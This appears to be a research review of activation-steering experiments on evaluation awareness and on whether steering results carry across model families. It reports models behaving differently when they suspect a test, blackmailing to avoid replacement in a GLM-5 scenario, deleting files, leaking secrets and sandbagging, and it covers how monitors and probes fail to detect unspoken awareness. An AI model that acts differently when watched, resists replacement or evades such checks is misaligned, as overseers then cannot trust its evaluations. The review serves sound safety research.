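In the scenario with the maintenance window, the unsteered model refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. It deleted them when the testing vector was subtracted. Anthropic treats this as suggestive evidence that awareness of a test can affect behaviour even when the model does not express it. But the steered model did not reason about whether it should delete the files, so steering may simply have impaired its judgement.

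### How much the ten controls show

The misbehaviour itself is probably not a fluke. If a vector changes eight of 100 answers and all eight get worse, the sign test gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.008. Multiplying by 14, the number of vectors tried, gives 0.11, so the best vector's result alone is weaker evidence.

Comparing that vector with ten controls isn't conclusive either, because the p-value can't be lower than 1/11, or 0.09. Comparing the ten chosen features with the ten random ones as groups is more informative. For example, if five chosen features raised misbehaviour and no random ones did, the probability that all five would fall in the chosen group by chance would be 252/15,504, or 1.6%.

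A vector can also have a real effect when the measured rate of misbehaviour is zero. Suppose a random vector adds 2 to the log odds of misbehaviour. If the model misbehaves 0.1% of the time, the rate rises to 0.7%, and a test with 100 prompts will often record no cases. If the model starts at 50%, the same vector raises the rate to 88%. The random features may therefore have moved Sonnet 4.5 towards misbehaviour without raising the rate enough to detect.

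Another problem is that the random features did not match the contrastive vectors in length, because Anthropic multiplied all those vectors by one coefficient without first normalising them to equal length.

Anthropic also steered the model, at a lower strength, in 50 longer conversations in which another model played the auditor. The largest increases in concerning behaviour were clearly outside the range that random features produced. The concerning behaviour was mostly complying with harmful instructions or going along with leading scenarios. The steered model did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

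### What the 2026 system cards add

By 2026, how often a model mentioned being tested had become a poor measure of whether it recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute asked models after each interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate of spontaneous mentions of testing fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

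The February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 also reports a repeat of the steering experiment. In the passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing awareness modestly increased some misbehaviour in automated audits, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on other evaluations. The card gives a competing explanation, that considering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model spots people trying to misuse it. In that case, the vector removes a safeguard that would also work with real users.

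As thezvi remarks, this should not be hard to test. Anthropic could apply the same vector to known misuse attempts from real users. If compliance rose on those attempts as well, the honeypot result would be little evidence of how the model behaves when nobody is testing it.

The vector may not remove awareness at all. thezvi reports that steering Opus 4.6 reduced spoken awareness but had little impact on unspoken awareness, at least by some measurements. If so, the extra misbehaviour may come from something else that the vector changed. However, the measurement is doubtful because it relies on an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation. Donnelly and colleagues tested such oracles on a model whose awareness they could observe. The best one scored 0.63, where guessing would score 0.5. The best score without the oracle's special training was 0.58.

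*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a Claude system card reporting that one awareness vector raised misbehaviour above the unsteered rates of Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The random controls and the other awareness vectors had much smaller effects. The contrast with the random controls is good evidence that the direction matters, but the small effects of the other awareness vectors weaken the claim that the successful vector worked by removing awareness.

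According to Donnelly and colleagues, the April 2026 card for Opus 4.7 still used the pair of prompts about testing and conversation. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low, but recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

Vectors unrelated to testing can also change how often Claude models misbehave. *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that vectors for peaceful and relaxed emotions made destructive actions more common. Vectors for frustration and paranoia made them less common, apparently because the model deliberated more. An awareness vector that also made a model less suspicious could therefore make it misbehave more often without changing what it believes about the test.

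### Unrelated vectors on GLM-5

The strongest challenge to the method comes from *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model*, by Joseph Bloom's model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute. The team used GLM-5 to repeat Anthropic's experiment, with a scenario in which a model working at a fictional company can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced.

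In *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a machine-written news summary, Smith reports as the main result that one of the team's control vectors changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for evaluation versus deployment. The control vector was the difference between two sentences about a woman placing a book on a shelf, one with the top shelf and the other with the bottom. The team steered all layers at once and used mathematics and tool-use tests to check that the model still worked.

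The book vector's effect depended on its sign. Steering towards "bottom shelf" usually led to blackmail. Steering towards "top shelf" often led the model to say it was in an evaluation, and it did not blackmail anyone. General damage to the model wouldn't easily explain these opposite effects. The book vector may overlap by chance with a direction that affects suspicion or refusal. The overlap need not be large, as the *SteerCheck* audit found for sycophancy. Computing the cosine between the book and evaluation vectors would be a quick first check.

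A control vector is meant to show how large an effect a vector can have without the intended meaning, so it does not have to be neutral. Smith therefore seems wrong to conclude that unrelated vectors make a bad baseline because they are not neutral. It is better to use many unrelated pairs, apply each in both directions, and test whether the awareness vector has a larger effect than nearly all of them. One book vector shows that a large effect is possible, but not how common it is, and Smith's summary gives no rates.

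The results are also harder to interpret because the effect of a vector did not always grow with its strength, and because one vector could reduce both how often the model mentioned testing and how often it misbehaved when it did not. The team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real gaming of evaluations, but calls for more work before anyone relies on those experiments. It also had promising early results with vectors that change what the model thinks a test is for, instead of whether it thinks there is a test.

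### Automated graders and a Gaussian control

A 2026 experiment on Qwen3.6-27B shows how a plausible label for a steering vector can cover several things. The vector came from 270 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt described a script checking the answer and the other described a human evaluating it. Both describe a test, so the vector concerns the kind of grader. Steering towards the script made the model more willing to take violent actions and more Machiavellian on personality questions, while steering towards the human mostly did the opposite.

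Another researcher pointed out that the prompts also differed in what the grader rewarded. The script checked for the correct answer and the human judged overall quality. The researcher rebuilt the vector, separated the two differences, and added a Gaussian control (a random vector of the same length). These are the percentages of runs in which the model caused a death or leaked company secrets, at a strength of 0.3 in each direction:

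| Vector | Death, negative | Death, positive | Leak, negative | Leak, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (positive = script) | 14 | 84 | 34 | 92 |
| Who grades | 32 | 74 | 82 | 90 |
| What the grader rewards | 22 | 92 | 38 | 92 |
| Gaussian | 54 | 36 | 94 | 48 |

Reversing the original vector changed the death rate by 70 points, compared with 18 for the Gaussian vector, so the direction probably matters there. For leaks, the changes were 58 and 46 points, which is much less convincing evidence that direction matters. At a strength of 0.1, both vectors changed the leak rate by 16 points.

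The label "automated grader" is also incomplete, because in these two scenarios the grading criterion accounts for at least as much of the effect as the grader's identity. The grader's identity mattered more on a test of reward hacking (scoring well by the stated rule at the expense of a good answer). These results come from one Gaussian draw and apparently about 50 runs per cell, so the standard errors are up to 7 points. They still show that a random direction can have a large signed effect on a safety test.

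### Models with a visible sign of awareness

Nobody can directly check whether steering an ordinary model restored the behaviour it would show in deployment. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by using a model organism, which is a model they train to have a known trait so that they can test methods for finding or changing that trait.

Donnelly and colleagues describe a model that Hua and colleagues (2026) trained to write Python type hints in evaluations but not in deployment. Type hints are notes in a program about the kind of data it handles. The model also treated any interaction with a fictional evaluation company as a test. Steering towards deployment reduced the type hints, as it should for this model. The result is useful because the team knew what to look for, but a vector that merely made the model write sloppier code could also remove type hints. Steering in the opposite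 direction and checking the quality of the code would help rule that out.

In November 2026, Donnelly and colleagues published a model organism that doesn't depend on code. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B in two stages:

1. They trained it on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models called X100, which add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in an evaluation.
2. They trained it on edited examples of its own reasoning, so that it kept the symbol but stopped discussing tests.

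The team then compared system prompts with a steering vector built from 16 pairs of prompts by Hua and colleagues. Every run told the model that it was an X100. The table gives the percentage of answers with the symbol:

| Questions | No further statement | Prompt: "not being evaluated" | Prompt: deployed for a customer | Vector towards deployment | Prompt: under evaluation | Vector towards evaluation |
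|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7 | 0.1 | 98.3 | 90.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9 | 0.5 | 97.9 | 79.1 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 63.2 | 0.9 | 61.0 | 37.9 | 83.3 | 62.6 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 94.3 | 40.8 |
| WildChat (real user messages) | 14.8 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 0.9 | 62.1 | 37.5 |

The best prompt, which tells the model that it is not under evaluation, removes the symbol almost completely, while the vector leaves it on 91% of MMLU answers. But the vector beats the prompt about deployment on all 14 question sets on which the team steered the model, so an experimenter who tried only that prompt would have concluded that steering works better than prompting.

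The team tuned the vector more than the prompts. They compared five directions at 11 sets of layers and three strengths, then refined the best, but wrote only one prompt for each condition. Stronger steering would not have closed the gap without reducing accuracy. On a set of 500 questions, the chosen strength reduced how often the symbol appeared from 98% to 47%, with almost no loss of accuracy. A slightly higher strength reduced it to 30%, but accuracy fell by 7.4 points.

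One of the five directions was the difference between "You are not currently being evaluated" and a statement that the model was being evaluated. In the first search, this vector reduced use of the symbol only from 98.2% to 80.5%, although nearly the same words in the system prompt removed it almost everywhere. The vector from Anthropic's pair about testing and conversation did slightly worse, at 84.0%. The vectors therefore lack much of the effect of the words they were built from.

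The comparison favours prompts in one respect, because the model learned a rule that refers explicitly to evaluation and the most successful prompt states that the rule does not apply. Nothing indicated to the model that this statement was false. The steering tests also lack a random-direction control, so some of the vector's effect on the symbol could be unrelated to its specific direction.

The symbol also doesn't cover every kind of awareness. It appears in response to exam-like questions but rarely appears in response to suspicious requests, so the results are better evidence about quizzes than about honeypots. On agentic misalignment scenarios, the kind that the GLM-5 study used, it appeared in 0.4% of answers even when the prompt said that the model was under evaluation.

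### Directions that detect a test and directions that change behaviour

Donnelly and colleagues also used the symbol to check whether probes can detect awareness that the model does not mention. Just before the reasoning began, the best of ten probes had a median score of 0.66 across four sets of questions. This was within the range of the controls, since twelve neutral directions, given the same choice of layers, had a 95th percentile of 0.69. The vector that steered best scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

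*AxBench* found the opposite pattern, with good detection but poor steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* found a direction that could distinguish evaluation from deployment framing, with a score of about 0.81, but did not detect deliberate underperformance. A high probe score is therefore poor evidence that subtracting the same direction will reveal what a model would do outside a test.

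The way researchers extract the vector can add to the problem. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reads the activation at the closing bracket of a multiple-choice answer because fixed positions often captured padding or the end of the text. This is a sensible correction, but the vector could partly encode the answer letter unless A and B are balanced.

Models may have more than one kind of test awareness. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separated Qwen3-32B's remarks about a test of ability from its remarks about a test of boundaries. Under every steering condition, compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher with remarks about ability than with remarks about boundaries. A steering vector that changed the mix of the two could change compliance even if the model mentioned testing just as often.

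### Why testers may still prefer a vector

A sentence saying that the situation is real can itself look like part of a test, so it may not be a good replacement for the vector, although the model-organism results might suggest otherwise. Ordinary users seldom tell a model that nobody is evaluating it, and a model trained on text about safety testing may treat the reassurance as a clue that it is being tested. A vector leaves the text unchanged, so it adds no new clue and lets the tester compare answers to exactly the same scenario.

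Some evidence suggests that a prompt's wording can make a model aware that it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that removing metacognitive instructions, which ask a model to reflect on its own thinking, eliminated this awareness even in capable models. This suggests a prompt control in which testers remove the clues from the scenario instead of denying that it is a test, which can seem suspicious. The same study found that the plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the scenario, so rewriting the task may be the best place to start.

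Vectors are therefore reasonable as an extra check, but not as a way to measure deployment behaviour. The 8–9% for Sonnet 4.5 doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave with real users, because Anthropic chose the steering strength to make effects visible, and steering can produce internal states that no prompt would. The random features make it less likely that disturbance alone explains that result, but the book vector on GLM-5 and the Gaussian vector on Qwen show that a handful of controls can't rule out accidental effects.

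A stronger experiment would compare the awareness vector with several dozen unrelated contrastive vectors, applied at the same layers and with equal KL divergence, and would also test the scenario without the clues that it is a test. If removing the clues and subtracting the awareness vector both led to the same misbehaviour, and the unrelated vectors rarely did, accidental overlap would be a poor explanation. If only subtracting the awareness vector led to it, the testers would have learned more about the vector than about how the model behaves in use.

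## Whether results hold across model families

Most of the studies so far steered between one and four models. Whether their results hold across model families (models from one developer that share an architecture and training lineage, such as Llama 3) is really three questions, each with its own experiment:

| Question | What the experimenter carries to the new model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
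| Does the recipe work again? | The example pairs, search grid and selection rule, but not the vector | The new model unsteered and with random vectors |
| Does the vector itself carry over? | The vector, after a conversion between the two models' activations | A vector built in the new model, and converted random vectors |
| Does the ranking stay the same? | The whole contest between steering, prompts and random directions | The ranking in the first model |

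A result can hold across model families in one sense but not in another. A recipe for building steering vectors might work in every model even if no vector still works after being converted for a different model. Steering might also beat the unsteered baseline in every model but lose to a prompt in half of them.

### Is it the dataset or the model?

Tan and colleagues concluded in 2024 that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. They built CAA vectors from the same 40 datasets in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, then measured the log odds of the answer matching the target behaviour at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a straight line to the results for each dataset and used its slope as the measure of steerability. The order of the datasets by steerability was similar in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The correlation fell to 0.59 when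 the prompt included instructions that encouraged or discouraged that behaviour.

A rank correlation compares the order of the datasets but not the size of the effects. If three behaviours have slopes of 4, 3 and 2 in one model and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in another, the correlation is 1, but steering is ten times weaker in the second model. The finding, which rests on only two models, therefore helps an experimenter decide which behaviours to try first in a new model, but not whether steering will work there.

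### Three other methods on up to 36 models

The widest survey of models is by Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*. They tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. None of the three adds a behaviour vector like CAA's:

- **DoLa** adds no vector. It compares the next-token probabilities at the last layer with those that an earlier layer would give, and favours tokens whose probability has risen.
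- **A function vector** is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with worked examples of a task, such as giving antonyms. The program adds it to the residual stream of a prompt without examples.
- **A task vector** is the activation from a prompt with five worked examples. It replaces the activation in the new prompt.

The original DoLa paper covered only the first Llama family. On ten models from seven families, Da Silva and colleagues found:

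| Benchmark | Improved | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, one correct option | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| FACTOR (choosing the factual continuation of a news text) | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Only the first Llama improved clearly on both benchmarks, from 26% to 32% on TruthfulQA and from 58% to 63% on FACTOR. Pythia gained three points on TruthfulQA and lost three on FACTOR, and the other two gains were one point each. These are the best scores from about nine settings per model, so chance should have inflated DoLa's results. The team's explanation is that in many models the right and wrong answers become probable at the same layer, so an earlier layer adds little.

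For the other two methods, the team measured how often the vector recovered a given share of the accuracy that five worked examples produce. The table gives the percentage of combinations of model and task, over 11 tasks:

| Share of five-example accuracy | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, full search | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47 | 76 | 69 |
| At least 75% | 37 | 68 | 54 |
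| At least 90% | 20 | 52 | 35 |
| 100% | 12 | 28 | 16 |

The full search tries eight head counts and eight strengths at every layer, which gives 2,048 settings for a 32-layer model, but the function-vector tests used only 50 word pairs per task. Some of the difference between the first two columns is therefore probably due to the best setting scoring well by chance, and the failures are more trustworthy than the successes. The team compared the models' architectures and found nothing that explained which models failed, apart from some unusual behaviour in Gemma 2 9B.

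Part of the variation may come from what each model can do without steering. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors on 12 tasks in six models. On naming a word's broader category ("dog" to "animal"), accuracy with the vector was 8.5% in a Llama base model and 90.2% in a Gemma one. Across tasks, steering success correlated at 0.72 to 0.87 with the model's accuracy without examples or steering. A vector may be able to trigger only abilities the model already has, so a cross-model study should report how well each model does the task without steering next to each steering result.

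Da Silva and colleagues' results are strong evidence that a method can work on the model family used in the paper that introduced it and fail on most others. They are only indirect evidence about CAA, because its vectors and target behaviours differ from those in the study.

### Predicting failure from the activations

An experimenter could check a new model before steering it if its activations could be used to predict which vectors would fail. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun et al., 2025) tested two possible predictors on 36 multiple-choice datasets. Directional agreement is the cosine between each example pair's activation difference and the mean difference. Separability is d′ between the two groups of activations along the steering vector.

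Both predicted larger effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way, which about a third of all answers did, ranging from 3% to 50% between datasets. The work also supports Tan and colleagues' emphasis on the dataset, because vectors from different types of prompt performed about equally well on any one dataset, even though their cosine similarities were as low as 0.07. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which appeared online in 2026, argues that steering fails when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

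These results all come from one layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the predictors have passed a test across behaviours but not across models. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) reports that a related measure of geometric stability correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with steerability across 35 to 69 models. But those are sentence-embedding models, which turn text into vectors and don't generate text, and "steering" there meant lowering a classifier's accuracy. The correlation also fell to about 0.10 on real film reviews for a version of the measure that needs no labels. For models that generate text, the predictors take little enough compute to calculate every time, but a good value doesn't replace running the steering itself.

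### Faithful chains of thought in three models

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, July 2026) varied the model, the dataset and the examples used to compute the steering vector. Models answered multiple-choice questions that included a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. A chain of thought was unfaithful if the model followed the cue without mentioning it. The vector was the mean difference in activations between reasoning that mentioned the cue and reasoning that did not, and the outcome was the change in how often the model mentioned the cue.

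On GPQA, with a vector built for each cue, the changes in percentage points were:

| Cue | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford professor | +2 | +5 | +6 |
| Answer in XML metadata | −7 | −2 | +4 |
| Hint about the grader | +2 | +6 | +1 |
| Unethical insider tip | −1 | −4 | +18 |

Each cell has 129 to 143 questions. The paper reports how many answers changed in each direction, which gives paired standard errors of about 3 to 5 points. Only the +18-point change is more than two standard errors from zero. With the Stanford cue on other datasets, Gemma-3 12B gained 10 points on BBH and 26 on MMLU, while the other two models' gains were near zero. On MMLU, the share of cue-following answers that hid the cue fell from 31% to 5%.

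These results qualify the claim that steerability is a property of the dataset. The dataset matters a lot within Gemma-3 12B, but whether steering has much effect at all depends on the model. Size may be the reason, since the 12B model is the largest, but three models from two families are too few to separate size from other differences. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025), however, steering between languages helped the smaller Gemma 2 models more.

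Nguyen and colleagues also applied each vector to the other cues and datasets. A vector's effect depended on where they applied it and hardly at all on where it came from. Across datasets, a transferred vector's effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the vector built for the test dataset, but only at 0.22 with its own effect on the dataset it was built for. The 0.97 fell to 0.75 when they used separate questions for the two measurements, because effects measured on the same questions share some of the same chance variation. In Qwen, vectors from BBH and MMLU did not help on those datasets but did help on GPQA.

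The team interprets this as broad transfer of a useful feature. However, the same pattern would appear if a push in any direction had this effect, because the effect would then depend only on the model and the questions. The experiments include no random vectors, so they can't rule this out. The geometric evidence is mixed. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four cue vectors had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, but the BBH vector transferred without pointing the same way as the other dataset vectors.

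An empty cell is not evidence of poor transfer if the vector also had no effect on its original dataset, because there was no effect to transfer. The team chose the layer separately for each cue and dataset, with choices ranging from layer 7 to layer 41 on GPQA in Gemma-3 12B, so some differences between datasets may come from the choice of layer.

### The same recipe, the opposite vector

The same recipe can also produce a strong but different effect in a second model. Yuan and Vlachos built their contradiction vector in both Llama and Qwen. The Llama vector made the model answer "contradiction" too often, while the Qwen vector pushed the model towards "entailment" and cut false "contradiction" answers from 270 to 129 out of 500. Averaging the two models' results would show a modest effect and hide that the vectors have opposite effects.

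### Converting one model's vector for another

Two models' activations usually have different lengths, and even with equal lengths the individual numbers mean different things. Researchers therefore fit a linear map from one model's activations x to the other's activations y on the same text, as Vitenko did within Qwen3:

y ≈ xA + b

A steering vector is a difference between activations, so the constant b cancels:

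(x₁A + b) − (x₂A + b) = (x₁ − x₂)A

If the map that converts steering vectors between models includes a constant, it adds the same push to every vector. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) drops the constant for this reason. It moved vectors that steer a model to answer in a given language between Gemma-2-2B and 9B, and they worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) keeps the constant when it converts contrastive activation addition (CAA) vectors from small to large models, so the control should be a random vector converted with the same map, including the constant.

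Such controls changed the conclusion in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026). Syed trained four small models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families on insecure code, and the models then inserted code into answers to ordinary questions. Subtracting a vector built in the same model reduced the number of such answers by 21 to 51 out of 115. Random vectors of equal length changed that number by at most two in three of the four models, and the result for Gemma was borderline.

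Six of the 12 possible conversions between models also worked, removing 13 to 46 such answers. All six failed the specificity test, because a random or perpendicular vector had at least half the effect. Each control had the same length as the vector it was compared with, so the converted vectors may have been long enough for any direction to work.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, reached a more favourable result in November 2026. They converted refusal vectors between 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and measured refusals of harmless requests. Their score is recovery:

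recovery = (effect of converted vector) / (effect of the target model's own vector)

If a model's own vector raises refusals by 80 points and the converted one by 40, recovery is 50%. The results depended on the prompts behind the map:

| Prompts used to fit the map | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics only | 2% |
| Ordinary questions from nine domains | 54% |
| Ordinary questions plus harmful and harmless requests | 102% |
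| Control: random vector through the ordinary map | 0% |

This happens because the team fitted the map with ridge regression, which shrinks directions in which the training prompts vary little. If the prompts' total squared variation along a direction is s and the penalty is λ, the map keeps a share s/(s + λ) of that direction's component. With λ = 1, a direction with s = 9 keeps 90%, and one with s = 0.1 keeps 9%. Mathematics problems hardly vary in harmfulness, so a map fitted only on those loses the refusal vector almost entirely. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the training prompts was enough for full recovery on average.

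This is good evidence that refusal vectors correspond across families, since recovery was 102% both within and between them. However, it covers only one steered behaviour and leaves out Mistral-7B as a target because its own vector hardly worked. The method also saves little effort for refusal, since the same 32 requests were enough to build a vector directly in the target model, with 97% recovery.

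Armstrong and colleagues' success doesn't overturn Syed's result. Steering with a random vector rarely makes a model refuse harmless requests but may easily stop it from adding stray code, so refusal is probably the better test for exposing a weak vector. Syed also fitted the maps on only 115 prompts and steered at the last layer.

### Does the ranking stay the same?

Prompts seem more consistent across models than vectors. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that prompting scored around 3.0 on its combined measure in all three models. RePS, the trained vector that narrowed the gap on AxBench, averaged 2.43 for personality, 2.37 for sentiment and 2.25 for language features. Vectors matched or beat prompts only for the broadest version of each behaviour.

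When two methods perform similarly, which one does better can change from one model to the next, even between models from the same developer. For example, steering with Heyman and Vandeputte's constant vector at every layer outperformed prompting on Llama-3.2-3B but did worse on Llama-3.1-8B.

Whether steering beats control vectors also varies by model. In Raj's tests, CAA clearly beat sign-randomised vectors in nearly all settings on Llama 2 but in only about half on Llama 3.1. In SteerCheck, the fact-checking gain on Qwen did not recur in the other two models. In FaithSteer-BENCH, CAA's gain against hallucination on one Llama 2 model was absent in the larger one. Steering that beats random directions in one model may not do so in another, so the control is worth running on each new model.

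### Comparing layers and strengths fairly

Layer 20 is near the end of a 26-layer model and a quarter of the way through an 80-layer one. The usual solution is relative depth, which steers each model at the same fraction of its layers. This is a good starting point but a poor fixed rule. Armstrong and colleagues tried each model's own refusal vector at three depths, and these were the highest refusal rates on harmless requests at any strength:

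| Model | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38% | 88% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A study that steered every model at its middle layer would have reported that refusal steering fails in Qwen2.5-72B. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) offer a likely reason in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. Across 42 pairs of models, layers corresponded roughly in order of depth, but each layer in one model matched a band of layers in the other. The same problem may explain why, in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), joy vectors applied at matched depths had almost no effect in MiniCPM-o (0.02), compared with 0.55 in Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.42 in Phi-4-Multimodal. The paper treats MiniCPM-o as a boundary case, but only a search over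 its layers could show whether the steering method or the choice of layers failed. A fairer design would test the same short list of relative depths in every model and use selection questions to choose among them.

Raw strengths are even less comparable. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured the strength at which a refusal vector reaches the midpoint of its effect, first in ordinary chat and then with the model working as an agent that uses tools:

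| Model | Chat | Agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |

The chat values differ by a factor of almost 500. Moving to the agent setting shifts Gemma's midpoint about 70 times as far as Qwen2.5-7B's in raw units, but the two shifts are nearly the same when expressed as ratios. Nguyen and colleagues used a strength of 5 in all three of their models, including Gemma-3 12B. They steered a different behaviour at different layers from Pinto, but the difference in scale between models is still a reason to doubt that a strength of 5 steered all three by comparable amounts.

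Armstrong and colleagues scale the push to the model instead:

h′ = h + α·m·r

where r is the steering vector at length 1 and m is the median length of the model's activations on ordinary text. The smallest strengths that worked then ranged from 0.1 to 0.8. That is still an eightfold range, so each model needs its own small search, or a match on KL divergence.

### Why four sizes are not four confirmations

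Models in one family share architecture, training data and often a recipe for later training, so whatever helps steering in one probably helps in its siblings. Here are invented gains for six models:

| Family | Gain in each model | Family average |
|---|---|---|
| A (four sizes) | +8, +9, +7, +8 | +8 |
| B | +1 | +1 |
| C | −2 | −2 |

Four of the six models belong to family A, so the statement "Steering helped in five of six models, by 5.2 points on average" is true but misleading. Averaging across families instead gives 2.3 points, but that figure doesn't represent the effect in any one family.

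The cost of relying on one family depends on how much families differ. Suppose true gains vary between families with a standard deviation of 4 points, and between sizes within a family with one of 2 points. As an estimate of the gain in a typical family, the average over m sizes of one family has a standard error of

√(4² + 2²/m)

If the effect of steering varies with a standard deviation of 4 points between model families and 2 points between sizes within a family, the standard error of the estimated average effect across families is 4.5 points for one model and 4.1 for four sizes from the same family. Testing one model from each of four families reduces it to 2.2 points. Under these assumptions, four sizes from one family provide about as much information as 1.2 independent models.

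*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) provides evidence of this family resemblance. Trait vectors remained useful when the researchers exchanged them between two variants of OLMo-3-7B, but not when they exchanged them between families. Vitenko's brevity vector worked in Qwen3 models up to 235B, with a new strength for each. This is good evidence about model size, but it doesn't show whether the vector would work in other families. Even models with different family names may not be independent. For example, the Llama and Qwen versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill both learned to reason from the same model's output.

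The model is the smallest sensible unit of replication, and the family is often a better one. Testing more questions or behaviours makes each model's result more precise but does not add a replication. Pinto counts Qwen2.5-7B once although it appears in two experiments. Armstrong and colleagues have 110 ordered pairs but only 11 models, each of which appears in 20 pairs. They therefore compute confidence intervals by resampling whole models, which makes the intervals two to three times as wide as resampling pairs would.

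With three or four families, any interval estimate for language models in general will be wide, so the main results table should give each model its own row, with its unsteered score, prompt control and random controls. An average across models can hide differences between them. When Gao and colleagues tested whether steering responds to context, many of their negative estimates came from Qwen and Mistral, while Llama-3.1 had small positive estimates in several conditions.

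### Models that outsiders cannot steer

The cross-family evidence here covers only open-weight models, because steering requires access to the activations. Da Silva and colleagues limited their survey to open models for this reason. Converting a steering vector from one model for use in another doesn't remove the restriction, since fitting the map between them also requires the target model's activations. Some open models are also too large for a small laboratory to run. Armstrong and colleagues ran their two largest models with weights compressed to 4 bits, so their large and small models differ in weight precision as well as size.

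Only the developer of a closed model, or someone the developer gives access to, can run steering tests on it. When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten random features as controls, outsiders could not add more random features or try the vectors on other scenarios. Outsiders can still run the prompt and sampling controls through the public interface to measure the score that a steering vector would have to beat.
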